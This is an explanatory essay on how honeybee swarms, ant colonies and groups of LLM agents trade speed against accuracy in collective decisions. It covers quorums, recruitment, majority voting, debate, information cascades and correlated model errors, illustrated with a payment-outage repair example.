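# Speed versus accuracy in collective decisions by groups of AI agents

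## How animal groups and AI groups reach decisions

In collective decision-making, the members of a group settle on one option that the whole group then acts on. Committing early saves time but raises the risk of a mistake, because the group has gathered less evidence. Biologists call this the speed-accuracy tradeoff, and they have studied it for decades in honeybee swarms and ant colonies, which choose their nests without a leader. Groups of AI agents now face the same tradeoff. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) reasons, plans and uses tools over many steps, and engineers often run several agents on one task.

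Suppose an online payment service has gone down and five agents have to repair it. There are three candidate fixes: restart the servers, undo the latest software release, or switch to a backup database. A wrong fix wastes twenty minutes and may do further damage. Each agent can read some of the logs in a minute or two, but the logs are ambiguous and no agent has checked all three fixes. The group could act on the first plausible diagnosis, or all five agents could investigate, compare findings and look again while customers still can't pay.

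### The best-of-n problem

Researchers in swarm robotics call this kind of choice a best-of-n problem, in which a group must settle on the best of n options when no member has compared them all reliably. *The Best-of-n Problem in Robot Swarms* (Valentini, Ferrante and Dorigo, 2017) defines it formally. A swarm of N robots has decided once at least (1 − δ)N of them favour the same option, where the designer sets δ well below one half and δ = 0 means all of them must agree. Each option has a quality, which the robots try to estimate, and a cost, the average time one robot needs to sample that quality once. The cost can sway the outcome even though no robot measures it. If an agent can check the restart in one minute and the backup database in ten, reports about the restart will come in ten times as often, and the restart may gather support for that reason alone.

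Three measures describe how well a group has done. Speed is the time to a decision. For AI groups, it can be measured in seconds, rounds of discussion, model calls or tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). The choice of unit matters because five agents working in parallel may take no more seconds than one agent but use five times as many tokens. Accuracy is the probability that the group commits to the best or correct option. Cohesion is the degree to which all members end up with the same option. A group can lack cohesion even if no member chose badly. In *Improving Decision Speed, Accuracy and Group Cohesion through Early Information Gathering*, Stroeymeyt, Giurfa and Franks (2010) offered 33 ant colonies two identical good nests that were new to them, and all 33 colonies split between the two, at least for a while. In the payment outage, a split could be worse than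 either choice, since one agent may be restarting the servers where another is undoing the release.

Decisions based on more evidence usually take longer. As *Collective decision-making in microbes* explains, a decision maker has to sample the options or collect what others have learned, then work out an answer, then carry it out, and each step takes time. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent observations, so halving the error takes four times as many observations. Members of a group can share the observing, but then they have to pool the results, which can spread early biases. In a robot experiment reported in *Bayesian Decentralized Decision-making for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), communication between the robots shortened decisions but made convergence on the wrong option more likely for this reason.

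The tradeoff is a strong tendency, but it has exceptions. In another experiment, Stroeymeyt and her colleagues let colonies explore a good nest and a mediocre one for a week before forcing them to move. These colonies moved faster than they did when both sites were new to them, and they also favoured the good nest more strongly. They still needed time to gather the information, but they did so earlier, when their old nest was intact and waiting did no harm. An operations team does something similar when it rehearses a rollback before any outage. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* (2026) reports a different exception, in which colonies chose more accurately but took no longer when the candidate nests differed in more respects, because the choice was easier.

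### How a honeybee swarm chooses a home

In late spring or early summer a strong honeybee colony divides. The old queen leaves with about half the workers, and the swarm, up to 10,000 bees, hangs in a cluster from a branch while it looks for a hollow tree. In *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms*, Seeley, Visscher and Passino (2006) describe how the swarm chooses its new home, drawing on their own experiments and on observations the German zoologist Martin Lindauer made in the 1950s.

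Only about 5 percent of the bees search for a site as scouts, according to Rangel and colleagues (2010), while the rest sit still and save energy. Several hundred scouts fly out separately and find a dozen or more cavities. Because they search at the same time and in different directions, the swarm has a wide range of options within hours. This step mostly helps accuracy, since a swarm cannot choose a good site that no scout has found.

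A scout that has found an acceptable site returns and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the cluster. The angle of her run indicates the direction of the site, and its duration indicates the distance. She also dances longer for a better site. Her first dance may contain 100 or more circuits for an excellent cavity but only a dozen or so for a mediocre one. The dance is a form of recruitment, an action that brings other members to examine or support an option. Recruits may dance in their turn, so support for a site attracts more support. This process, called positive feedback, speeds up the decision, because without it a small difference between two good sites could take days to show.

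Each recruited bee judges the site for herself, which is the main safeguard against positive feedback spreading one scout's mistake. She learns only the location from the dance, then flies to the site, inspects the cavity, and dances for it only if she too finds it good. A scout's misjudgement can therefore waste another bee's trip, but the other bee does not automatically adopt it.

Seeley and Visscher (2003), in *Choosing a home*, studied how scouts detect that the choice is complete. They watched the cluster and two nest boxes at once in four swarms on Appledore Island in Maine, which has almost no natural cavities. The start of preparations for flight coincided with a build-up of scouts, some 10 to 15 or more, at one box. Lindauer's records had suggested that scouts relied on agreement among the dancers, since the dances usually narrowed to one site before the swarm left, but Seeley and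 Visscher found that agreement was neither necessary nor sufficient for preparations to begin. In one swarm, preparations twice began while the dances were almost evenly divided between the boxes.

That number is a quorum threshold, the number of supporters at which the group, or a member, commits to an option. The 2006 article describes another experiment that tested this idea. The researchers placed five identical boxes side by side at one site, so that scouts who would have crowded into one box spread over five. The four swarms took 442 minutes on average to take off, compared with 196 minutes when they had a single box. The site was equally attractive in both conditions, and only the crowding differed. The quorum helps accuracy because many bees must inspect the site before the swarm commits, and it saves time because the swarm doesn't have to wait for every dissenter.

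Once the quorum is present, scouts return to the cluster and press themselves against other bees while vibrating their wing muscles. This "worker piping" prompts the swarm to warm its flight muscles to 33 to 35 degrees Celsius. Warming up usually takes an hour or more. During that time, the remaining disagreement tends to die out because scouts dance less with each return from a site and stop signals interrupt dancers for rival sites. The few times Seeley and his colleagues saw a swarm take off while scouts were still dancing strongly for several sites, it could not fly away and apparently had to settle and continue deliberating. The bees can therefore start preparing for flight before they agree, but they need something close to consensus to fly to a new site.

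Honeybee swarms can be slow to choose a nest site, but they choose rather accurately. One swarm in 1997 took about 16 hours of dancing, spread over three days, to choose among 11 sites. Given four mediocre nest boxes and one excellent one, swarms chose the excellent one in four of five trials, although scouts never found it first.

### How rock ants move house

The rock ant *Temnothorax albipennis* lives in crevices in small colonies. Those that Franks, Stuttard and colleagues (2015) collected on the Dorset coast for *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality* had 24 to 92 workers. When a nest breaks open, scouts leave to look for another. A scout that finds a cavity inspects it thoroughly against several criteria, including darkness. If she accepts it, she goes home and leads a single nestmate back to the site in a tandem run, during which the follower learns the route.

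Tandem running is extremely slow, but the slowness is useful. Each recruit assesses the site herself and may then begin to recruit too. Scouts recruit more readily to better sites, so numbers build up sooner there, but still one assessed visit at a time. Each ant estimates how many nestmates are at the site from how often she bumps into them, which takes her about two minutes. Once the site holds a quorum, she stops leading tandem runs and starts carrying nestmates and brood in. Colonies raise the quorum in calm conditions and lower it in harsh ones.

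Carrying nestmates is three times as fast as leading them by tandem running, and it moves ants that have not inspected any site. Pratt, Mallon, Sumpter and colleagues (2002), in *Quorum sensing, recruitment, and collective decision-making during colony emigration*, found that only a third of a colony's workers recruit and that the passive majority is carried. In their model, the quorum rule can lead a colony to the best site even when few ants have visited more than one, because mass transport begins only where enough active ants have accepted the site.

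Ants use information differently once they switch from tandem runs to carrying. Stroeymeyt, Giurfa and Franks (2017), in *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants*, describe the switch as a quorum response, a sharply nonlinear rise in the probability of committing as the number of supporters grows. An ant relies mainly on what she has seen for herself until that number reaches a threshold, after which she goes by the number of nestmates present and commits regardless of her own assessment. Conforming is quick and takes little effort, and it does the least damage late in the process, after a fair number of ants have already judged alone.

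Bees and ants thus use different signals to reach much the same solution. *Polya's Bees* (Golman, Hagmann and Miller, 2015) models both as a search with positive feedback that runs until some option reaches a quorum. The group acts late if the quorum threshold is too high and can settle on a poor option if it is too low.

### Four arrangements of AI agents

Designers of AI groups rarely use the terms "recruitment" or "quorum", but their systems often contain these mechanisms, in a prompt or in a line of code that ends a loop. An auditor has to find them before judging whether their settings make sense. Four arrangements account for most cases.

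The simplest method is to run agents in parallel and count their answers. In the payment outage, each of the five agents would study the logs and name a fix before seeing any other agent's answer, so its vote is independent. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, define majority voting as returning the most frequent of these first answers. With three fixes proposed, two votes out of five can win, so this rule has no real quorum, unlike a rule that acts as soon as three agents agree. Majority voting also involves no recruitment or feedback. The group needs one round and waits only for its slowest member. The method's weakness, as *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) points out, is that a plain count ignores differences in expertise, so the agent that happened to read the database log gets one vote like the others.

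In multi-agent debate, agents first answer separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own, usually over several rounds, before a final vote. Recruitment occurs when one agent's message persuades another. This creates feedback, because an answer that gains supporters appears more often in what every agent reads next. Choi et al. model an agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. In each round, the agent adds to each answer's weight the number of agents it can see that gave that answer, so popular answers gain more weight whether or not they are right. Choi et al. prove that under this rule an agent's expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round. The proof leaves out the reasons that agents give one another, which might in principle move them toward the correct answer.

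Their experiments suggest that the reasons did not help much. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, a single copy of the model Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72 percent accuracy. Five copies reached 77 percent by voting, 74 percent after two rounds of debate and 71 percent after five rounds. The model is small by current standards, but voting still accounted for most of the gain in a repeat of the comparison with a larger model. The result fits poorly with a tradeoff between speed and accuracy, since the extra rounds took time without improving accuracy, presumably because the agents were going over each other's answers without adding new evidence.

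In a debate among AI agents, the rule for ending the debate serves as the quorum. According to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), a debate may end when all agents agree or when a majority vote decides. Agents keep revising their answers as they read, so agreement in one round may not last. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) distinguishes answers that happen to match in one round from agreement that survives further refinement. Support can also lapse among bees. In one of the Appledore swarms, the piping began, dwindled when the scouts left both boxes, and resumed only after they came back.

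In a third arrangement, an orchestrator agent hands out work, collects reports and decides. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, note that the orchestrator's instructions determine how it combines the reports, whether it may override them and when it stops. The instructions may therefore include an explicit quorum, such as acting when three reports agree, but often they do not. The representative agent in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), for example, is told to review all responses and form one conclusion, but not how much agreement that requires, so the quorum is in effect one, the orchestrator itself. Recruitment occurs if the orchestrator sends more agents to check a promising report, and feedback occurs if their reports lead it to send still more.

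Kim and colleagues compared such designs on tasks that require many steps and tools, giving single agents and groups the same overall budget. On financial analysis, an orchestrated group raised the success rate from 35 to 63 percent because its members could search news and company filings in parallel. On a crafting task from the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, the same design cut success from 57 to 28 percent. Agents looked up recipes and inventories they could already see, and used up the budget reporting to each other. Overall, coordination added an overhead of 263 percent for debate and 285 percent for an orchestrator, relative to one agent working alone. An "independent" design, with an overhead of 58 percent, did badly on several tasks. However, its last step only joins the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so its failures are not evidence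 against voting.

In the fourth arrangement, agents act in turn, and each sees what earlier agents chose. This arises whenever agents append their verdicts to a shared ticket or chat channel. Suppose each agent's own reading of the logs points to the right fix 60 percent of the time and to each wrong fix 20 percent of the time. The first two agents choose the restart. The third agent's reading points to the software release. If it reasons correctly, it will still choose the restart, because two readings outweigh one and the odds favour the restart over the release by three to one. Its choice adds no information, but the next agent sees three votes for the restart and has even less apparent reason to differ.

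Economists call this an information cascade. The positive feedback is as strong as it can be, because once the first two votes match, every later agent ignores its own evidence and copies them. Two matching votes at the start therefore act as a quorum, although no designer chose it. On these figures, the first two agents choose the same wrong fix in 8 percent of cases, and adding a hundred more agents after them would not help. Real agents need not follow this reasoning, but *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that groups of LLM agents are prone to such cascades. Acting in turn is quick because the agents need no rounds of discussion, but its accuracy may depend almost entirely on the agents that go first.

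### Where insects and AI agents differ

A recruited bee goes to the tree and inspects the cavity for itself. In a debate over a fixed question, an agent that reads a peer's conclusion and argument can only think again about the same material. Ten agents endorsing a diagnosis may therefore be relying on one look at the logs, whereas ten scouts at a cavity have each inspected it. The difference is smaller when agents have tools. In the payment outage, an agent that reads a colleague's diagnosis and then queries the database itself behaves much like a recruited scout, and a designer can require it to do so.

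Differences between individual insects also affect the outcome. In the 2017 study by Stroeymeyt and colleagues, the ants that had visited a nest most often before the move had an estimated 0.89 probability of committing to it with no nestmate inside. The estimate was 0.23 for the next most experienced group and zero for the rest. Well-informed ants therefore moved first and had the most influence. AI groups often consist of copies of one model, as in the main experiments of Choi and colleagues. Random sampling varies the copies' wording and sometimes their answers, but because they share their training, they tend to make the same mistake on the same case, which is known as correlated error.

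The choice of model can matter as much as the written rules. In the simulations in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed majorities more strictly and held its own position less firmly. A team that upgrades its agents may therefore reduce the number of supporters an option needs to sway each agent, even if the procedure stays the same.

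AI groups have some advantages over bee swarms. A bee's dance conveys a location and a degree of enthusiasm, but she cannot show her nestmates what she saw. An agent can paste the relevant log lines into its message so that others can check the evidence without repeating the search, though Kim and colleagues point out that agents must compress what they know into messages and lose some of it. Software can also store every independent vote before discussion begins, which gives auditors a record that a swarm does not leave. However, an early mistaken message also stays in the transcript for every later agent to read until someone removes it, whereas a scout bee stops dancing after a few trips.

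## Gathering independent judgements before agents confer

Before any agent reads another's answer, the designer has to decide whether a group is worth the extra time and computation, how many agents to run, how much they should differ and how long they should work separately. These decisions depend mostly on whether the agents make different mistakes, because a vote can correct an error only if most of the voters do not share it.

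### What a majority vote can add

The usual case for a group rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. It concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct. *When the crowd gets it wrong* lists its assumptions: the voters are about equally competent, they judge independently, and a simple majority decides. If each of N voters is right with probability q, the majority is right with probability

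P = Σ C(N, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(N − k), summed over every k greater than N/2,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of N. Suppose seven agents each have a 70 percent chance of picking the better of two fixes. The chances that exactly four, five, six or seven of them are right are 22.7, 31.8, 24.7 and 8.2 percent, so the majority is right 87.4 percent of the time. Enough agents of this kind would bring the vote as close to certainty as anyone likes.

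By the same arithmetic, a majority vote is less accurate than the individual members if they are usually wrong. Seven agents that are each right 40 percent of the time reach the right answer only 29 percent of the time by majority. With three or more options, the correct answer only has to be the most common one, so the result depends on how the errors are distributed. If agents choosing among three fixes each have a 45 percent chance of picking the right one, larger groups will choose it more reliably when the errors split evenly between the two wrong fixes, but if each agent has a 50 percent chance of picking one particular wrong fix, larger groups will choose that one more reliably.

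A group can also do worse than its members would alone when the choice is easy. In a 2013 experiment covered in National Geographic's *Madness of crowds single ants beat colonies at easy choices*, Sasaki and colleagues had *Temnothorax* colonies and isolated ants choose the better of two nest sites, and varied the difference in quality. Colonies chose better when the difference was small, but single ants did better when it was large. The researchers used a mathematical model to explain both results by positive feedback. This feedback adds up many faint preferences, which helps when the sites are similar, but it can also commit the colony to a worse site that happened to gain support early. A lone ant puts more effort into comparing the two sites and is unlikely to miss a large difference.

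Agents that vote separately have no such feedback, but voting still adds little when the choice is easy. If three independent agents are each right 98 percent of the time, their majority vote is right 99.9 percent of the time but uses three times the tokens. It makes sense to try one agent first and use the group for the kinds of cases that agent often gets wrong.

A long list of options may be another reason to use a group. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* reports earlier research that found single ants prone to choice overload, in which too many options impair the choice, and to decoy effects, in which an inferior option changes the preference between two others. Colonies are prone to neither, perhaps because many of their ants know only one site. A designer could likewise give each agent only a few of the candidate fixes to examine.

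### How often language models share errors

Condorcet's result weakens quickly when the voters are not independent. Suppose that on half of all cases the seven agents all give the same answer, which is right 70 percent of the time, and on the other half they judge independently, which makes the majority right 87.4 percent of the time. The group's overall accuracy is then the average of the two, or 78.7 percent. Adding agents improves accuracy only on the independent half, and even if that half reached 100 percent, overall accuracy would be 85 percent.

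Two good models will often agree because both are right, so their overall agreement rate doesn't show how often they share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This rate was substantially higher for models that were individually accurate, and for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. A group chosen from the top of a leaderboard may thus tend to make the same mistakes.

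*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured how shared errors affect a majority vote. When models missed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3 percent accuracy, while the best single model reached 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

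The benchmark's conclusion that voting does not help is somewhat too broad. A team can pick the best of 15 models only after testing them, and the vote may well have beaten a typical model. Still, a team that already knows its best model for a task has good reason to check whether the mixed group beats it before paying for the other 14.

AI models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The models' average was 0.78 when the analysis excluded questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data.

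If n forecasters have equally large errors with correlation r, their average is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that figure above 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1. This comparison probably overstates the difference, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction, and the human range comes from earlier research on other questions. GPT-4o is also an old model by now. Newer models are more accurate, but if accurate models share more of their errors, greater accuracy alone will not make them more independent.

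A team can measure how often two models make the same mistakes by testing them on past cases with known answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer every question five times, because a model's answers vary from run to run. For any two models, it pairs every answer from one with every answer from the other, which gives 25 pairs per question. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, it counts those where both are wrong in the same way. Some questions have a tempting wrong answer that almost any model would give, so the method compares this count with the count expected from the two models' error rates and from how often other models' wrong answers coincide on that question. Two models whose count exceeds this baseline are a poor choice for the same group, even if both score well.

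Agents can differ in more than their underlying model. In *Computational model of collective nest selection by ants with heterogeneous acceptance thresholds* (2015), Masuda, O'shea-Wheller and colleagues simulated ants choosing between a good nest and a poor one. Some ants accept either nest, while choosier ones accept only the good nest and move on if they are recruited to the poor one. No ant needs to compare the nests, yet in the version of the model without random variation, the good nest always reaches the quorum first. A designer could imitate this by telling some agents to accept a diagnosis only if a log entry directly confirms it. Agents can also start from different evidence, such as separate logs. This reduces correlated errors when they come from a shared misleading document, but it does not help if the models share a misconception about how databases fail.

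### How many agents to run

In the examples so far, correlation limits what additional agents can contribute, but it never makes a larger group less accurate. *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (Kao and Couzin, 2014) shows how it can. In the paper's main model, animals choose between two options using two cues. Each animal samples the first cue independently, while the second gives every animal the same information, like a landmark that the whole group can see. Each animal votes according to one of the cues, and the majority decides.

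The payment outage could work in the same way. Suppose the agents have narrowed the choice to two fixes. Each agent has a 60 percent chance of relying on logs it has sampled itself, which point to the right fix 70 percent of the time. Otherwise it relies on a status dashboard that all agents see, which is right 60 percent of the time. Each agent then has an 82 percent chance of voting correctly when the dashboard is right, and a 42 percent chance when it is wrong. A very large group will therefore choose whichever fix the dashboard points to, even though most of its members relied on their own logs.

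| Agents | Independent errors | Same answer on half the cases | Shared dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 74.2% | 70.1% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 78.7% | 71.8% |
| 15 | 95.0% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 85.0% | 60.0% |

With the dashboard, a group of seven does best, and a very large group does worse than a single agent. When the dashboard is wrong, a group of seven still has a correct majority about a third of the time, because by chance enough of its members read their own logs and read them correctly. This is much less likely in a group of hundreds, where chance differences between members average out.

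Kao and Couzin derive the condition under which groups keep improving as they grow. The probability p that a member uses its own cue must exceed 1/(2r), where r is the reliability of that cue. This means that more than half the members must hold correct information that they gathered separately. In the outage example, p would have to exceed 71 percent. The condition held in 31 percent of the combinations they considered, and in 50 percent if the animals always followed the more reliable cue. It never held if the animals picked a cue at random. These percentages are shares of mathematical settings, so they do not measure how often real groups meet the condition.

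Their other model has no shared cue, but conditions sometimes worsen everyone's evidence at once, as when a current disturbs a smell in the water. If the disturbance pushes each member's accuracy below one half, a large group will be reliably wrong while it lasts. The best group size in such cases is usually either one or as large as possible. For AI agents, an outage that corrupts the logs would worsen everyone's evidence in this way.

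One remedy is to divide a large group into modules. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* finds that such groups decide as if they were smaller, which can help when members share a cue. Animals may have other reasons to live in large groups and so have to rely on modules. A designer of AI groups can usually run fewer agents instead, which saves tokens, or better still, have more of the agents look at evidence of their own.

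### Sharing options without sharing verdicts

Complete isolation has a cost too, since agents that never communicate may each overlook the best option. Bees communicate about where to look but judge for themselves, and List, Elsholtz and Seeley (2008), in *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making*, tested in a simulation whether they need both. Their 200 scouts chose among five sites with qualities of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10. The probability that an idle scout takes up a given site is

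(1 − λ) × the chance of finding it unaided + λ × the share of scouts dancing for it.

The parameter λ sets how much dances direct the search. Another parameter, μ, is the probability that a scout copies a dance without judging the site. At μ = 0, every scout's dance reflects its own somewhat inaccurate assessment of the site.

The researchers ran each setting 250 times. A site was a clear winner if it had more than twice the support of the runner-up and over 20 percent of the scouts were dancing. With λ at 0.2, the best site won clearly in only 11 runs, and 238 runs had no clear winner. With λ at 0.5 it won clearly 104 times, and with λ at 0.8 it did so 246 times. Even when individual assessments were much noisier, it won clearly 199 times at λ = 0.8. Recruitment mainly prevented indecision, but it also improved the choice. When the most popular site was counted as the winner regardless of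 its margin, the second-best site won 63 runs at λ = 0.2 and none at λ = 0.8.

The result depended on scouts judging sites for themselves. In an example run where every scout copied dances without assessing the site, support suddenly surged for the second-worst site. The opposite extreme of λ = 1 also failed, because scouts never looked at unadvertised sites. *Independence and interdependence in the nest-site choice by honeybee swarms* solved a simplified version of the model with tools from statistical physics and found largely the same behaviour.

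AI agents could do the same by posting candidate fixes early and withholding their verdicts. An agent would write that the database backup is worth checking and say where its log is, but would not say whether it thinks the backup will work. After every agent had examined the candidates and recorded its vote, the software would reveal all the votes at once. A small share of the agents should ignore the posted list and search freely, for the same reason that λ = 1 fails.

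How long the agents need on their own is harder to settle. Bate, Pilgrim and Mann (2026), in *Indecision and accuracy under social information across groups sizes*, model agents that gather noisy evidence separately and commit once they are confident enough. Every agent sees each commitment immediately and also draws conclusions from others' hesitation. An agent alone is right 73 percent of the time and takes 0.47 time units on average. In groups of ten, the average time falls to 0.11 to 0.14, and the average member is right about 78 percent of the time. By Condorcet's formula, a majority vote among seven agents that each decided alone with 73 percent accuracy would be right 91 percent of the time, but the group would have to wait for its slowest member.

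In this model, the average member's accuracy peaks at a finite group size, even though all the evidence is independent. In a very large group, some agent commits almost at once, before the rest have learned much. If that first decision is wrong, nearly half the others happen to lean the same way and follow it. The majority's accuracy still rises with group size, so these individual errors matter most where each agent acts on its own decision, as when one agent restarts the servers before the rest have finished reading. Agents that are still undecided after the others follow the first decision also choose less accurately later. In larger groups, the next of them to commit is right only about 65 percent of the time.

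Hiding early answers would prevent the rush, but only if the software also waits for enough answers. In the model in *Impact of correlated information on pioneering decisions*, even modest correlation between the agents' evidence could make a majority of the first few agents to decide less accurate than one agent picked at random. A fixed deadline for all agents, or a vote by a smaller group chosen in advance, would avoid favouring the agents that answer fastest.

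Agents may still gain from conferring after voting. In simulations in *The wisdom of stalemates*, groups that exchanged opinions until they reached consensus were substantially more accurate than groups that only counted their initial votes. The advantage was greatest when members shared a cue, which is when Kao and Couzin found that large groups fail. Language models may not benefit as much, since Choi and colleagues found that debate did no better than a vote. A team that stores the independent votes can at least compare the group's answer before and after discussion.

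### Groups that gain speed and accuracy together

Fish looking out for predators can gain both speed and accuracy by forming larger groups, rather than trading one for the other. *Larger groups make better decisions* (2011), a University of Sydney news release, describes an experiment in which Ward and colleagues let mosquitofish swim down either arm of a Y-shaped channel, one of which contained a replica predator. They tested fish alone and in groups of two, four, eight and sixteen. Single fish chose the safe arm about 56 percent of the time, while groups of eight or more chose it almost 90 percent of the time and typically took less than half as long.

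A majority vote could not have produced this gain, since 15 independent voters who are each right 56 percent of the time would be right only 68 percent of the time as a group. The fish seem instead to have shared the work of watching for predators. IGB's *Two decide faster and more clever than one* (2011), a press release from one researcher's institute in Berlin, gives a single fish's accuracy as around 50 percent and reports that repeated tests found no fish that were better than others. Fish in larger groups changed direction less often, which the researchers took as a sign that each was watching a smaller area. Once one fish had seen the predator, the information spread almost immediately.

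Letting any member raise the alarm can produce many false alarms. If each of 16 members independently gave a false alarm in 5 percent of harmless cases, the group would have at least one in 56 percent of them. Wild fish appear to avoid this problem. Science of Intelligence's *Better together* summarises a field study of more than 200 encounters between birds and sulphur mollies in a Mexican river. Larger shoals responded faster and more often to real attacks, but no more often to harmless flights overhead. The researchers do not know how the fish manage this, but they doubt that a simple quorum explains it, because a shoal can contain hundreds of thousands of fish that cannot all watch one another.

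AI agents can split up a search in the same way when the evidence can be divided. In the payment outage, five agents could each read a different log and immediately report any clear fault, attaching the log lines so that another agent can check for a false alarm. The group would finish sooner and miss less than one agent reading everything. Dividing the work this way helped in Kim and colleagues' financial analysis task. It helps little when all agents have the same short document, or when each step depends on the one before.

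Ants gain speed and accuracy by starting early, as the colonies with a week to explore did in the experiment described above. In a version with a single good nest, Stroeymeyt and colleagues found that informed colonies discovered and assessed the nest faster but were no faster at carrying their nestmates there. Their ants crossed the arena quickly only when heading towards the nest they knew, so they had evidently remembered its location rather than simply become better at searching.

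The evidence is stronger for speed than for accuracy. When 22 colonies chose between a good and a mediocre nest, the final choices of informed and uninformed colonies did not differ significantly, although informed colonies had moved a larger share of their members and brood into the good nest. Uneven early knowledge can also bias the choice. In later simulations by Stroeymeyt and colleagues, colonies decided faster when informed ants more readily accepted the nest they knew, but they also more strongly preferred whichever nest more of those ants had visited. This did no harm because the simulated nests were identical, but it could if the scouts had mostly visited the worse nest.

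For a team of AI agents, the equivalent would be to collect evidence before an outage. Agents could time each fix in a rehearsal, record which services depend on the database and write separate notes on past failures, giving each fix similar attention. During the outage, they would only have to check what had changed. The ant experiments make this plausible but do not show that AI agents would gain as much. A direct test would give prepared and unprepared groups the same new incidents and count the tokens used in preparation as well as the time to repair. Tests of retrieval in agent debates address only part of the question, because fetching documents after the problem arrives still takes time when time is short.

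## Making better options gain support faster

Once each agent has judged alone, the designer has to decide how much the agents may influence one another's judgements. Exchanging views improves the group's choice only if good options gain supporters faster than bad ones. If an option's quality doesn't affect how fast it gains supporters, the exchange amplifies whichever option took an early lead by chance.

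### Advertising in proportion to quality

In July 2007, researchers on Appledore Island offered honeybee swarms two nest boxes, one of 40 litres and one of 15. Colonies have a 74 percent chance of surviving the winter in hives of the larger size and a 28 percent chance in the smaller size, because they can store more honey in the larger hives. Over seven trials, the researchers marked 78 scouts and counted the circuits in their waggle dances.

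Scouts spent about as long inspecting one box as the other, but they advertised the large box much more. After their first visit, 76 percent of the scouts from the large box danced, compared with 43 percent from the small one. Over all their returns to the swarm, scouts from the large box averaged 89 dance circuits each, and scouts from the small box averaged 29. Each scout visited only one box, so none compared the two. The swarm could still favour the better box because the scouts that had visited it danced more.

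Individual scouts were unreliable. Eight of the 41 from the large box never danced. When the researchers paired one random scout from each box, the large box received more dancing in 81 percent of the pairs. With six scouts per box, it received more in all 40 comparisons. This noise does the most harm at the start, when a site may have only one or two visitors. In the five trials with one excellent box and four mediocre ones, the only wrong choice occurred because neither of the two scouts that found the excellent box danced. Scouts seem to have a partial safeguard against this, since 86 percent of those that discovered a box danced after their first visit, compared with 55 percent of later visitors.

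Scouts dance less with each return, which gives a better site a further advantage. In these trials, each dance had about 17 fewer circuits than the one before, and scouts stopped dancing after less than half an hour on average. If a scout starts with 80 circuits and drops 17 at each return, she performs 230 in total. If she starts with 40, she performs only 69, less than a third as many. This decline also limits how much support one mistaken scout can create. In a computer model of the swarm, removing the decline made decisions faster but less accurate.

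AI agents' support doesn't automatically fade like this, and they can endorse the same fix just as strongly in every round. The software could imitate the bees by giving an agent's endorsement less weight each time the agent repeats it, unless the agent adds new evidence. This analogy still needs testing on language models.

### Recruitment as draws from an urn

Golman and colleagues model recruitment as draws from a Pólya urn. Each option has its own colour, and the urn starts with the same number of balls of each colour. Each draw takes a ball at random and returns it with v more of the same colour, where v is the option's quality. The draws continue until one colour has at least τ balls, where τ is the quorum. Each ball represents an agent exploring an option, and drawing it represents that agent returning home and recruiting v others.

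Suppose the urn starts with one ball for a good fix, with v = 2, and one ball for a poor fix, with v = 1. At τ = 3, the good fix wins if it is drawn first, because it then has three balls. If the poor fix is drawn first, it has two of the three balls in the urn and wins if it is drawn again next. The poor fix therefore wins with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

At τ = 5, the good fix needs two draws and the poor fix needs four. The poor fix wins all of the first four draws with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 = 1/5. It can also win on the fifth draw if exactly one of the first four went to the good fix, which adds 3/35 for a total of 2/7. The higher threshold lowers the error rate from 33 to 29 percent but raises the average number of draws from 1.5 to 3.2. The error rate does not fall steadily as the threshold rises, since at τ = 4 the poor fix wins 35 percent of the time.

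Golman and colleagues also prove that if the draws never stop and one option is better than all the others, its share of the balls approaches 100 percent. The number of balls of each colour grows exponentially at a rate set by its v, so the best option eventually overcomes any early disadvantage. A real group has to stop long before that, which is why it sometimes chooses the poor option.

If v is equal for all options, it gives none of them an advantage. The shares fluctuate at first, then settle, because each new ball changes them less as the urn fills. Chance alone determines where they settle. With two options, one ball each and v = 1, every final split is equally likely, so one option ends up with more than 90 percent of the support in a fifth of runs. With v = 2 for both, this happens in about two-fifths of runs. A large majority may therefore mean only that agents recruited strongly.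 To tell whether it reflects quality, an auditor has to check whether agents recruited more strongly for better options.

In the urn model, steady recruitment also counts for more than occasional bursts. Suppose a safe option always recruits one agent per visit, while a risky one recruits ten agents a tenth of the time and otherwise none. Both recruit one agent per visit on average, but Golman and colleagues' formula gives the safe option a 75 percent chance of winning at a quorum of 11. Favouring the safe option may be prudent when a bad choice would be ruinous, but it could also make the group miss the right answer if only one specialist agent can recognise it.

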